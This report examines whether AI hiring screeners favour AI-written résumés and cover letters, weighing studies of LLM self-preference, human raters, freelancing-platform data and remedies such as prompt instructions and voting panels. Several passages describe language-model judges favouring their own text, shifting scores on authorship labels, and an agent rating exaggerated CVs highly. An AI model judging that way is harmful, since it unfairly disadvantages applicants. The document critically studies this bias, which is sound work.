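The same experiment offers some evidence of self-preference even without labels naming who wrote each post. Gemini chose its own unlabelled posts 45% of the time, while the other two models chose Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of the time.

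*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds a more direct effect of telling a model that a text is its own. In one set of results, the judge gave its own work an average score of 5.16 when the work was correctly labelled and 4.60 when it was labelled as another model's. It gave other models' work 5.09 when the work was falsely labelled as the judge's own and 4.52 when it was correctly labelled. Changing the label moved the average score by more than half a point, compared with less than a tenth of a point for changing the true author.

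In a separate experiment without these labels, the same study found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness. This does not rule out recognition, since the material may have made it hard for the models to identify their own work.

Neither hiring experiment labelled applications with the model that wrote them, so labels cannot explain the results. Real applications rarely carry such labels either. But the label experiments show that information about authorship can change a model's judgement of the same text. If a screener could identify its own writing from the prose alone, that might have a similar effect.

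### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Better writing, familiarity and recognition can all contribute to the same choice. When GPT-4o revises Joan's summary, the new version may be clearer, more predictable to GPT-4o and easier for GPT-4o to recognise. Evidence for one cause doesn't rule out the others, and their importance may vary between screeners.

To separate these explanations, researchers could start with a set of facts about each candidate and have a human editor, the screener and several other models write summaries that include all of them. Human readers would rate the summaries' quality without knowing who wrote them, and people would check that no facts were missing. The researchers would also measure each summary's perplexity for the screener and ask the screener, in a separate prompt, whether it had written the text. They could then choose pairs of summaries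 for which the explanations predict different results.

| Pair of summaries | If quality is the cause | If familiarity is the cause | If recognition is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener's own and a human editor's, equally good and equally predictable | No preference | No preference | Prefers its own |
| Screener's own and another model's, equally predictable but the other is better | Prefers the other | No preference | Prefers its own |
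| Two by other writers, equally good but one more predictable | No preference | Prefers the predictable one | No preference |

The predictions about recognition apply only when the screener can identify its own text. The screener wrote neither summary in the last pair, so if it still prefers the more predictable one, recognition can't be the reason.

Existing studies already use parts of this design. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), models judge only other models' answers, some from the same family. The study records how probable each answer is under the judge model and tests whether this explains any preference for the judge's own family. Roy and colleagues built résumés with known differences in qualifications and had fifteen experts review paired versions, an approach that would help control for differences in factual content. But their tests varied qualifications, names and candidate order,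 and were not designed to isolate the effect of wording.

The experiment needs a screener that reveals the probability it gives to each word in a text. Llama-3.3-70B would be a good candidate, because researchers can run it on their own computers and it had the largest adjusted gap of the nine models in the revision test.

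## How human readers judge the same kind of text

Only human readers can show whether a screener that picks the model's version of Joan's summary over her own is making the choice a recruiter would have made. If people prefer Joan's version, the screener is rejecting text that an employer would have liked.

People are an imperfect standard, though. They skim, get tired and disagree with one another, so a study with few readers may measure little more than their own preferences.

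### Eighteen readers, thirty pairs each

Xu and colleagues recruited 18 readers through Prolific for their résumé experiment. Nine of them compared the candidates' own summaries with summaries written by a model, with three readers each for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

Each reader judged the 30 pairs and two more that checked whether they were paying attention. For every pair, they scored both summaries on clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality, then chose the better one. They could also give a reason. The researchers randomised the order and did not reveal who had written each summary.

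The task paid $12 for about an hour's work, with a $5 bonus for the 10% of readers who gave the most persuasive and detailed reasons. At that pace, readers had less than two minutes per pair to look at the résumé, read two summaries, give ten scores and make a choice. Some readers may also have had a chatbot write their reasons to try to win the bonus, which would weaken the study as a benchmark of human judgment.

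The readers and the screeners considered the same kind of pairs, but they had different information and answered different questions.

| | Human readers | Screener |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Two summaries and a link to the original résumé | Two summaries |
| Description of the pair | Two summaries of the same résumé | Two candidates' résumés |
| Question | Which summary represents the résumé better? | Which candidate's résumé is stronger? |

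These differences could lead human readers and GPT-4o to disagree without any favouritism. Human readers could open the customer service candidate's résumé, which GPT-4o did not have. A reader who did so would know about the degree regardless of which summary mentioned it, and might prefer the candidate's own summary because it was aimed at the right job.

The link to the résumé may also have partly undone the blinding. The researchers told readers that it led to the original résumé, and the sample résumé in the paper has its summary at the top. If the linked files also included the summary, anyone who opened one could see which summary was the candidate's own. Some readers might then have favoured it because it matched the résumé word for word.

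### What a score of 100% means

All three models chose their own summary even when the readers preferred the human-written one. In the 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues express this as a self-preference of 100%, which is the difference between two rates of agreement with the readers. GPT-4o's agreement rate was 100% when the readers preferred its summary and 0% when they preferred the human-written one.

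The percentage is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers do not report in how many of the 30 pairs the readers preferred the human-written summary. The score would be 100% if the readers preferred it in only one pair and GPT-4o picked its own summary there, or if they preferred it in 25 pairs and GPT-4o picked its own in all of them.

The number of pairs matters because a few pairs can't rule out much. Suppose GPT-4o sides with readers who prefer the human-written summary at some rate $r$. The chance that it never does so in $k$ such pairs is $(1-r)^k$. The table gives the value of $r$ at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly the highest rate of agreement that is still plausible given the result.

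| Pairs in which readers preferred the human-written summary | Highest plausible rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

If there were only three such pairs, GPT-4o could have disagreed with the readers on all of them by chance, even if it usually agrees with them. If it disagreed on all of twenty pairs, it would be very unlikely to agree with them more than about one time in seven overall.

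The readers' verdicts are also uncertain. The researchers took the majority view of three people for each pair of summaries. If each reader has a 70% chance of picking the summary that most people would prefer, a majority of three will pick it 78% of the time. The other 22% of verdicts would be wrong, so some of the apparent disagreements between readers and screeners would be readers' mistakes.

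Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that the small sample may have influenced the result. In their later version, they still report that the models picked their own summaries against the readers' judgement, and call this striking, but they omit the 100% figure and the warning about the sample.

### The missing number

The full experiment offers a better way to use human judgements. GPT-4o picked the human-written summary in only about 1.2% of its 2,245 pairs. If people prefer the human-written summary in a share $h$ of all pairs, then even if every one of GPT-4o's rare human picks fell in those pairs, it could agree with them no more often than

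$$\frac{1.2\%}{h}.$$

If people prefer the human-written summary in 20% of pairs, GPT-4o can make the same choice in at most 6% of those pairs. If they prefer it in 40%, the limit is 3%. Either result would show, without further experiments, that GPT-4o's choices reflect almost nothing of human preferences.

If the rate at which people prefer the human-written summary, $h$, is only 1%, GPT-4o's choices could match theirs almost perfectly. Its selection gap of 98 points would then show only that it writes better summaries than job seekers do. The adjusted selection gap is meant to account for this using word counts and similarity scores, but a reliable value of $h$ would check it more directly.

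Thirty pairs would give a rough estimate of $h$. If the readers had preferred the human-written summary in nine of them, or 30%, the true share could plausibly lie between about 17% and 48%. At any value in that range, GPT-4o's preferences would still differ greatly from people's. A fairly small study can therefore show that the readers and the screener disagree, as long as it reports the count and gives both the same task.

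Detecting a small preference between two models takes many more pairs. A later analysis of the readers' choices puts the 95% interval for Llama's apparent self-preference against GPT-4o at −22 to 47 points, so the result is no longer statistically significant. That is about the width expected from 30 independent pairs, so each group of three readers probably judged the same 30 pairs. The human labels are therefore not good evidence that any of the three models favours itself over another model.

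None of this shows how recruiters would choose. The researchers describe the readers only as people recruited through Prolific, and the task didn't require hiring experience. A recruiter who has read "results-driven professional" many times may skip past it, while someone who rarely sees a résumé may find it impressive. Recruiters also read with a vacancy in mind. The study's readers had no vacancy to consider and judged how well a summary represented a résumé, not whom to interview.

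### Products, research papers and films

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared language models with human raters outside hiring. Both groups chose between comparable options, one with a human-written description and one with an AI-written description. The study found that language models favour text written by language models.

The options were products described by advertisements, research papers described by abstracts, and films described by plot summaries. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*, the models preferred the AI-written descriptions more strongly than people did in all three categories.

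Comparing models' choices with people's helps to separate the quality of the writing from a preference peculiar to models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models choose the AI-written description 80% of the time and people choose it 60% of the time. People's preference is ten percentage points above an even split, which may reflect better writing. Better writing, as people judge it, does not explain the additional twenty points in the models' preference.

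Subtracting human preferences from a model's isolates a bias towards AI-written text only if people judge well, which may depend on the kind of text. A shopper may distrust a fluent sales pitch that a model accepts. The gap between their preferences would then reflect the model's failure to discount the pitch more than a preference for AI-written prose. Someone choosing between two abstracts has less reason to be suspicious, and may favour clear writing as much as a model does.

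Joan's letter is a sales pitch, but it also reports what she has done, and a recruiter may read it either way. The study did not test job applications, so its results can't show how much recruiters and screeners would differ. It also had few human raters. Having each of them judge many pairs would measure their own tastes more precisely, but it would not show whether other people share those tastes.

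Still, Laurito and his co-authors also found a preference for AI-written text in three settings that had no summaries with a missing degree or summaries written for an unnamed job. The preference in the résumé experiment is therefore unlikely to come entirely from the peculiarities of résumés.

The researchers also warn of a "gate tax". If AI systems increasingly decide which products and people get noticed, anyone who wants to get past them may have to pay for AI help with their writing. In the ten-applicant example, the last applicant not using AI faces this kind of cost.

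### Preferring a text, spotting it and penalising it

Recruiters' attitudes to AI-written applications are easy to misread because three things can affect their decisions. They may like or dislike the prose without knowing its source. They may believe, rightly or wrongly, that a model wrote it. And they may mark it down for that reason, however good it is. A recruiter could prefer the model's version of Joan's summary without realising that a model wrote it, but still reject it if told.

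Polls of hiring managers don't measure very well how they judge AI-written applications. A manager who says she rejects them is thinking of the ones she noticed, and can't count those she admired and took for the candidate's own work. She may also act differently when she has a vacancy to fill and few good applicants. If the pollster sells a product that promises to make AI text sound human, it also benefits from a finding that managers reject AI text.

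An experiment can separate the three by varying the text and the label independently. Each recruiter would get a real job description and Joan's full résumé, with one of her two summaries at the top. Half of the recruiters would also get a note saying that she had used AI to write the summary.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Joan's own summary and the model's, both without a note | A preference for one text when the reader doesn't know the source |
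| The model's summary with and without the note | The effect of disclosing that the candidate used AI |
| Joan's own summary with and without a false note | A penalty for the label itself, since she wrote every word |

The researchers would ask a recruiter who had written the summary only after the recruiter had decided whether to interview Joan. Asking earlier would prompt the recruiter to look for signs of AI that might otherwise have been ignored. People may react to a label as strongly as the models that Saraf and colleagues tested, or they may hardly react at all.

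Such an experiment needs many recruiters. Suppose half would interview Joan if they saw her own summary and 60% would if they saw the model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need nearly 400 recruiters for each version if each recruiter makes one decision. Showing each recruiter several candidates would reduce the number, although decisions by the same person are not fully independent.

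Detection matters because a recruiter who wants to penalise AI writing can only penalise the letters she suspects. The next table shows what the results would be for 100 letters if she suspected 70% of the AI-written ones and 30% of the others.

| AI-written letters in the pile | Correct suspicions | Wrong suspicions | Share of suspicions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 24 | 63% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
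| 80 | 56 | 6 | 10% |

If 50 of 100 letters are AI-written, nearly a third of the people she suspects wrote their own. Joan could be one of them, because job seekers were calling themselves "dedicated" and "driven" long before chatbots existed. She doesn't suspect 15 of the 50 AI users, probably those who edited the model's text most carefully. A penalty for suspected AI use would therefore fall mostly on applicants who used AI carelessly, but also on some who didn't use it at all.

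Comparing AI screeners with recruiters could be misleading if the recruiters rank AI-written applications low because they suspect AI use. If a screener ranks the same applications high, the disagreement does not show which of them judged the candidates better. The recruiters may be reacting to the use of AI and the screener to the polished writing, with neither giving enough weight to the candidates' work.

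### One vacancy at a law firm

Addleshaw Goddard, an international law firm, ran a small comparison in the summer of 2026. According to Clark's column, the firm had advertised a technical job in its human resources department and received 178 CVs. A similar vacancy would have drawn about 20 a year earlier.

The HR team worried that good candidates would find other jobs while it worked through the pile, so it tested how well an AI agent could sort the applications. The team set up the agent in the firm's internal version of Microsoft Copilot and gave it the job details and required experience, which included HR systems, programming languages and familiarity with AI. The agent quickly produced a list of the strongest candidates. The HR team read the applications separately and cut them down to about a dozen.

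The two lists did not match. The agent favoured CVs in which people with limited experience or marginal roles claimed exceptional technical achievements in record time or involvement in very large projects. The staff thought these applications looked too good to be true and had obviously been written with AI.

The firm's head of HR suggested to Clark that the AI-assisted CVs may have matched the requirements more closely, because AI tools make it very easy to tailor a CV to the advertisement. This fits the cover-letter audit by Pagan and colleagues, in which similarity to the advertisement had the largest influence on scores. She also suggested that the agent might have counted signs of AI use as evidence of skill with AI, which the job called for.

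That second idea would apply to few other vacancies. In an application for a technical job that involves AI, a chatbot's style is at least weak evidence of something the employer wants, although pasting a CV into a chatbot takes very little skill. In Joan's application for a bookkeeping job, the same style is no sign that she can close the books.

The column also raises the possibility that the agent preferred these CVs because AI had helped to write them. The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026) goes further in the line beneath its headline: "The signs are that it does". The law firm's experience can't support that conclusion, because the two lists contained different people who made different claims about themselves, and nobody gave the agent two versions of the same CV.

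The staff's complaint, as the column describes it, was also mainly about facts. They doubted that someone in a minor role had achieved so much so quickly. An experienced recruiter can judge this from knowing how long such projects take and who usually runs them. If the agent accepted the claims without question, it would have rated a person who exaggerated without help just as highly. AI may have made exaggeration easier and more fluent, but accepting exaggerated claims is a different fault from favouring a certain kind of prose.

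The mismatch is hard to interpret without knowing how many names the lists shared and how much two groups of staff would have agreed with each other. Two lists of a dozen names drawn at random from the 178 would share fewer than one name on average, so an overlap of five or six would be substantial agreement, and two recruiters working separately might not agree much more than that.

The firm hired someone the human team had chosen, not the agent's top candidate. The head of HR told Clark that such tools hold promise if used properly, but that human judgement remains very important. The hire does not show that the staff's list was better, because the staff also made the final decision. The agent's favourites may have been as weak as they seemed, or one of them may have been excellent but bad at describing a real achievement modestly.

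Addleshaw Goddard could have learned more by interviewing everyone on either list, using interviewers who didn't know which list each candidate came from. To test the wording alone, it could have had a model polish the CVs that staff had shortlisted, without adding any claims, and run the agent again. If those candidates rose by more than they moved between repeated runs on their original CVs, the polish would be the likely reason.

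## How employers on hiring platforms respond to polished applications

Freelancing platforms, where employers hire people for short online jobs, hold records of how thousands of employers responded when applicants' writing improved, whereas Addleshaw Goddard's staff were filling one job. Workers apply with a price and usually a short letter, which the employer sees beside their profile and past ratings. These employers were spending their own money, unlike the paid readers in the résumé experiment.

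### Help with spelling and grammar

The largest experiment, reported in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025), took place before ChatGPT. It covered 480,948 people who registered on a platform in June and July 2021 and began writing the profile that serves as their résumé there. A random half had a writing assistant that underlined mistakes in spelling, grammar and punctuation and suggested corrections. It also gave some advice on style, such as replacing "Rooms that are tiny" with "Tiny rooms", but the workers still had to write the text themselves. Wiles's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching*, describes the résumés as improved by AI but not entirely written by it.

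Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, covers the 194,700 people whose profiles the platform approved and who had written something in them. Fewer than half of the people who registered finished their profiles, and access to the assistant did not affect who reached this stage. Those with the assistant were 8% more likely to find work on the platform by mid-August, with a 95% interval of 3% to 13%.

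Jobseekers with the assistant did not send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the most likely explanation is that employers responded to better résumés. Writing improved most among the weakest writers.

Hourly pay was also 8.4% higher in the group with the assistant, but this figure covers only the people who found work. The assistant may have changed who those people were, for example by helping more applicants in well-paid fields, so the figure does not show that correcting a résumé raises a given worker's pay by 8.4%.

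The researchers wanted to know why employers reward good writing. What they call the clarity view is that a well-written résumé makes it easier to see what the applicant can do. The signalling view is that employers treat good writing as a sign of ability, in which case the assistant would hide a weakness and employers would later be disappointed with the workers they hired. Employers on this platform privately rate each worker out of ten when a job ends. The average rating was 8.84 for workers who had the assistant and 8.835 for those who didn't. The researchers take this as support for the clarity view.

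The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. If the assistant led employers to hire 108 people instead of 100, about 7% of the hires in the assisted group were extra. Had employers rated those extra workers one point lower than everyone else, the group's average would have dropped by 0.07, a small change given that the interval around that average runs from 8.74 to 8.94. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that they would probably have noticed if the extra hires were 0.2 standard deviations worse, which is hard to reconcile with an interval this wide. The ratings make widespread disappointment among employers unlikely, but the few people hired because of the assistant could have been somewhat worse at their jobs.

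The experiment also gave the assistant to only half of one summer's newcomers, so employers had little reason to trust good writing less than before. They might trust it less if every applicant had such help.

### Why an easy letter is worth less to the reader

A signal is information in an application that helps an employer tell strong candidates from weak ones. In economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory, an action can be a signal even if it is useless in itself, as long as strong candidates find it easier than weak ones do.

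Suppose Joan and Peter both apply for a small bookkeeping job online, and Joan is the better bookkeeper. Winning the job would be worth $200 to either of them, after allowing for the work involved. A letter written for this particular job raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points compared with a standard letter, so it is worth $20. Joan recognises the client's problem at once and can answer it in half an hour, which she values at $10. Peter would have to look up half the terms and would need two hours, or $40 of his time. Writing the letter pays only if

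$$\Delta p \times v > c,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the gain in the chance of winning, $v$ is the value of the job and $c$ is the cost of the letter. For Joan, $20 is more than $10, so she writes it. For Peter, $20 is less than $40, so he sends his standard letter. The client can pick the better bookkeeper by choosing the tailored letter, even if nothing in it is of any use to her.

If Joan and Peter both get a tool that writes tailored letters for free, Peter's cost falls from $40 to zero, and he sends one too. The client can no longer tell from the letters which applicant is better, so Joan's letter stops helping her, even though it is as good as before. The client has to go by price or past reviews instead.

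The theory therefore predicts that employers will reward tailored letters less once writing them no longer takes effort. Two studies of Freelancer.com, one of the largest freelancing platforms, test this prediction.

### When Freelancer.com offered to write the letters

In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile when the worker clicks a button. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't tell who had. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September of that year. After the launch, workers used the tool for 16.8% of letters. They sent more than three quarters of these within a minute of clicking the button.

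The researchers measured tailoring from 0 to 1, based on how many of the job post's distinctive words appeared in the letter. They compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Workers with access wrote most of their letters without the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most, which made good and bad letter-writers harder to tell apart.

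In this study, a callback is a private message from the employer to an applicant. Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%, an increase of about 5%. Cui and colleagues call this result only suggestive because it depends on the assumption that the two groups of workers would otherwise have followed the same trend, and a small departure from that assumption could account for the whole effect.

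The increase in callbacks is also larger than the change in tailoring would predict, which is another reason for caution. Access to the tool raised the average tailoring score by about 0.02. Before the launch, a letter with a score of 1 had a callback chance 3.66 percentage points higher than a letter with a score of 0, other things being equal, so a rise of 0.02 should have added less than 0.1 percentage points. The tool may have helped in other ways, perhaps by correcting workers' English, or the estimated increase may be too high.

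There is firmer evidence that employers began to value tailoring less. After the launch, tailoring's link to callbacks weakened by 52%, and its link to job offers disappeared. The table shows how many extra callbacks were associated with one standard deviation more tailoring, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Letters | Extra callbacks per 100 applications | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 0.51 | – |
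| After the launch, without the tool | 0.32 | −36% |
| After the launch, with the tool | 0.15 | −70% |

The reward for tailoring fell by more than a third for letters written without the platform's AI tool. Employers who can't tell which letters AI wrote can protect themselves only by giving less credit to all of them, including those written with care. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, so the loss for letters written entirely without AI could be different.

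Cui and colleagues found that the reward for tailoring a letter fell at every level of tailoring. This suggests that employers changed how they judged the letters, rather than keeping their old standards while more letters reached the point where further tailoring adds little.

Experienced employers adjusted more. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% among those who had hired someone before the launch, compared with 29% among the rest. The drop began in the first month, so employers had little time to learn from disappointing hires. They may have noticed how many letters were polished, or read about AI elsewhere.

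Employers also relied more on evidence that is harder to fake. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews. The share of jobs filled and the prices paid hardly changed.

The launch reached every employer at once, so the researchers had no unaffected employers to compare them with. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, and ChatGPT was available throughout the period. The platform's own tool may therefore account for only part of the change, and some of the letters in the "before" group were probably AI-written too.

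### Where the 19% figure comes from

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on the same platform over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. The two studies use different measures of tailoring, but they are not independent tests because they cover the same market of employers and some of the same months.

Galdin and Silbert had a Llama model answer nine questions about each application, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the goal of the task. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. If the model favours AI-written text, it could have scored the more recent letters too high. On a small sample, though, the difference between the model's scores and a human reader's was no larger than the difference between two human readers' scores.

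Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Between March and July 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85, a fall of 42%. Employers had good reason to value tailoring before ChatGPT, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote a more tailored letter and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024, a tailored letter no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

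Before ChatGPT, the average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the cover letter, so even a tool that saved little time could make the letter useless as a signal of effort.

The paper is better known for another result, that the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody observed this. It comes from a simulation, which Galdin and Silbert built by fitting a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT. In the model, each worker chooses a price $b$ and an amount of writing effort $e$ to maximise

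$$p(b,e)\,(b-c)-\frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)}.$$

Here $p(b,e)$ is the chance of getting the job, $c$ is the least the worker would accept to do it and $a$ is ability. The first term is the worker's expected profit. The second is the cost of the effort, which is lower for more able workers, as it was for Joan. The researchers then calculated whom employers would hire without the letters, if they knew only the price and a few facts such as the worker's reputation and country.

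| Result | Before | After | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut equivalent to one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 | Real hiring decisions |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 | Platform records |
| Average winning price | $113 | $108 | Platform records |
| Average winning price | $108 | $103 | Simulation |
| Hires from the most able fifth | – | 19% fewer | Simulation |
| Hires from the least able fifth | – | 14% more | Simulation |

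The real winning price fell by about as much as the simulated one. But applications per job more than doubled over the same period, which could have lowered prices by itself.

The simulated market is more extreme than the real one because it removes all the information in the letters, whereas employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. The simulation's result also depends on the finding that more able workers tend to need higher pay. Without letters, employers in the simulation choose more on price and hire cheaper, less able workers. The lower prices make up for the loss of ability, so employers are no worse off, while workers as a group lose about 4% of what they gain from the market.

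Galdin and Silbert had no test of the workers' skills, so they inferred ability mainly from effort. If a worker spends longer on a letter than the likely profit seems to justify, they assume that effort comes easily to her and therefore that she is able. A worker who was keen or had spare time would look able too. The link between effort and five-star jobs gives the assumption some support, but the 19% estimate is for workers whose ability was judged high in this way.

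Pagan and colleagues omit these qualifications when they cite the paper as "direct evidence" that widespread AI use causes employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. The paper has direct evidence that employers reward tailoring less, but not for the 19% drop in hiring.

### When employers get the writing help

AI can also weaken the signals that employers send to applicants. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton offered a random group of employers on a freelancing platform an AI-written first draft of their job post. Only employers received this help, although Pagan and colleagues describe the experiment as giving AI to both sides of the market. Employers offered a draft were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of hires did not rise.

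An earlier draft of the paper, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), has slightly different figures that help to explain this. Employers who were offered the tool were 20% more likely to post a job, and each post drew 5% more applications but was 18% less likely to lead to a hire. For every 100 employers who would have posted a job without the tool, 120 posted one when offered it. Together, the 120 received about 26% more applications than the 100 would have, since $1.20\times1.05=1.26$, and made about as many hires, since $1.20\times0.82\approx0.98$.

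The researchers found no sign that worse applicants were the cause. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and posts written with the tool were more generic. The effort of writing a post had also signalled that an employer was serious, and without that signal applicants wasted time on jobs that were unlikely to be filled. The experiment didn't measure how well people do the work once hired, and it can't show what happens when applicants use AI.

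It is unclear how much of the growth in applications on Freelancer.com is due to AI. Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications after the letter-writing tool launched, perhaps because the platform limits how many each worker can send.

### Whether a screener would adjust

Within months, employers on Freelancer.com cut the advantage they gave tailored letters by about half. A screener can't make this adjustment if its model and instructions stay the same. When it scores one letter at a time, it has no information about how many similar letters arrived that week or how the last hire turned out. In the cover-letter audit, for example, the screeners gave higher scores to letters that resembled the job advertisement, even though models wrote every letter.

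Employers can change a screener by rewriting its instructions or buying a newer model, and developers can train the next version differently. But a newer model won't necessarily give less credit for tailoring, and none of these studies followed a screener and human employers through the same change.

If Joan sends a plain letter, she is better off with an employer who has learned to discount polished ones, because a fixed screener will keep marking her down against a growing number of AI users. If she spends an evening tailoring her letter by hand, she may do better with the screener, which will still give her full credit for it, while the employer may suspect that a machine wrote it.

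### Why an 8% rise and a 98-point gap are not comparable

GPT-4o's selection gap over human-written summaries was 98 points, and the writing assistant raised hiring by 8%, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The selection gap comes from a choice between two texts about the same person, while an employer on a platform chooses among dozens of people with different skills, prices and reviews, and may hire nobody. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't by itself show that employers care much less about polish than screeners do.

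Even employers with the largest possible selection gap could produce an 8% rise. Suppose Joan applies for 200 bookkeeping jobs, and every employer chooses the best bookkeeper and considers the writing only to break a tie. She is clearly the best applicant for 12 of the jobs, ties with one other person for two more, and loses the rest to better applicants. If she and her rivals all write plainly, she can expect to win one of the two ties and get 13 jobs. If she alone polishes her résumé, she wins both ties and gets 14 jobs, about 8% more. Yet if these employers had to choose between a plain and a polished version of Joan's résumé, they would choose the polished one every time, which is a selection gap of 100 points.

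The writing help also differed. The assistant only suggested changes, which some workers probably ignored, whereas GPT-4o wrote new summaries. The shortlisting simulations are more like the platforms, but they include no prices or reviews.

A fair comparison would give an AI screener the same applications that the platform's employers received, including prices and reviews, and have it choose whom to hire. Researchers could then use the screener's and the employers' choices to measure the dollar value of a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring, and check whether that value held steady for the screener while it fell for the employers.

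## Ways to reduce the preference, and their costs

An employer might weaken its screener's preference for AI-written text by changing the screener's instructions, having several models vote, choosing a different model or changing what the model reads. Some of these methods could also make the screener worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones, and few tests of these methods checked for that.

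### Telling the screener to ignore authorship

The easiest remedy is to add a couple of sentences to the prompt. Xu and colleagues told three of their screeners not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumés, and to focus only on the quality of the content. The screeners then chose again between summaries they had written and summaries the candidates had written.

The table shows the adjusted gaps in points, along with the results of a voting panel the researchers also tried. The last column shows half the original gap, for comparison with the panel's results.

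| Screener | No remedy | With the instruction | With the vote | Half the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

With the instruction, Llama picked its own summary 65 times in 100, down from about 90. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still picked their own about 80 times in 100.

Xu and colleagues conclude that both remedies cut self-preference by more than half, and *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), a press release from the lead researcher's university, repeats the claim. But the instruction had that large an effect on only one of the three models. The gap fell by 62% for Llama, 26% for GPT-4o and 17% for DeepSeek-V3.

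The prompt told the screener both to ignore authorship and to focus on quality, so it's also unclear which instruction worked. Telling a screener to ignore authorship should help most if it favours text because it recognises its own writing, and less if it favours familiar phrases without judging who wrote them. The instruction to focus on quality might have changed the screener's choices by itself. Testing that instruction alone would have separated the two effects.

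The instruction costs almost nothing to run, but it could make some of the screener's choices worse. With the instruction, Llama switches to the human-written summary in a quarter of the pairs. These may be the pairs where that summary is better, or Llama may be switching more or less at random, which would only make it look even-handed. The researchers had human verdicts on 30 pairs for each of these screeners and could have checked whether the new choices agreed with people more often, but they report only the change in the gap.

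### Voting with two small models

For the voting panel, Xu and colleagues combined each screener with two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and took the majority vote. They chose these two because both had shown little preference for their own summaries. The vote cut the gaps by 60% to 71%, so the claim of "more than half" is correct here for all three screeners.

A vote like this would reduce the gap even if the small models contributed no judgement at all. Suppose both of them flip coins. A quarter of the time both choose the screener's own text, and it wins. Another quarter of the time both choose the human-written text, and that wins. In the remaining half they disagree, and the original screener decides. If it picks its own text with probability $p$, the panel picks that text with probability

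$$\frac14+\frac12\,p,$$

and the panel's selection gap is

$$2\left(\frac14+\frac12\,p\right)-1=\frac12\,(2p-1),$$

which is exactly half the original gap.

The coins halve all of the screener's preferences, including any preference for better text. A screener that picks the better of two summaries 90 times in 100 would do so $25+45=70$ times on this panel, so its mistakes would triple from 10 to 30.

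Of the two small models, Llama-3.2-1B chose almost at random in the main experiment, and Llama-3.2-3B was only somewhat more consistent. The reported gaps are less than half the original ones, perhaps because two models from the same family agree more often than they would if both chose at random, and so outvote the third model more often.

The regression could also explain the difference. If GPT-4o's partners chose at random, its own summary would win 74.4% of the time instead of 98.8%. If authorship then accounted for the same share of the log odds in the regression as before, the adjusted gap would be about 27 points. The same rough calculation gives 28 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 24 for DeepSeek-V3. The reported gaps are 30, 23 and 29 points respectively, so partners choosing at random could have produced most of the improvement.

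To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the panel still recognises good writing, but the paper doesn't report the panel's accuracy. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against this problem in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, which tests models that judge answers to general questions. Before measuring a model's self-preference, they give it 100 pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. They exclude any model that picks the better answer less than 80% of the time, because a model that chooses at random could otherwise pass for an unbiased one. A panel of one perfect screener and two that choose at random would fail this test, because it would be right only 75% of the time.

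The university's press release describes the vote as "model diversity", but the panel for Llama-3.3-70B was three Meta models. A panel of three capable models from different companies would be more convincing. It could outvote one member's preference for its own text while losing less accuracy, though it would cost roughly three times as much to run as a single model if their prices are similar. The three models would still share any general preference for AI-written prose, which voting would not remove.

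### Choosing a more neutral screener

An employer could instead buy a model that is less affected by who wrote the letter. The cover-letter audit by Pagan and colleagues ranks nine screeners on this, using a score based on how each one orders a candidate's eleven letters.

The middle place among eleven is sixth. If a screener ranks a writer's letter second for Joan, that writer gets $6-2=4$ points, and if it ranks the letter last, the writer gets $6-11=-5$. The researchers average these points over all 500 combinations of candidate and job to get $\bar g_w$ for each writer $w$. They then add up the averages, ignoring the signs:

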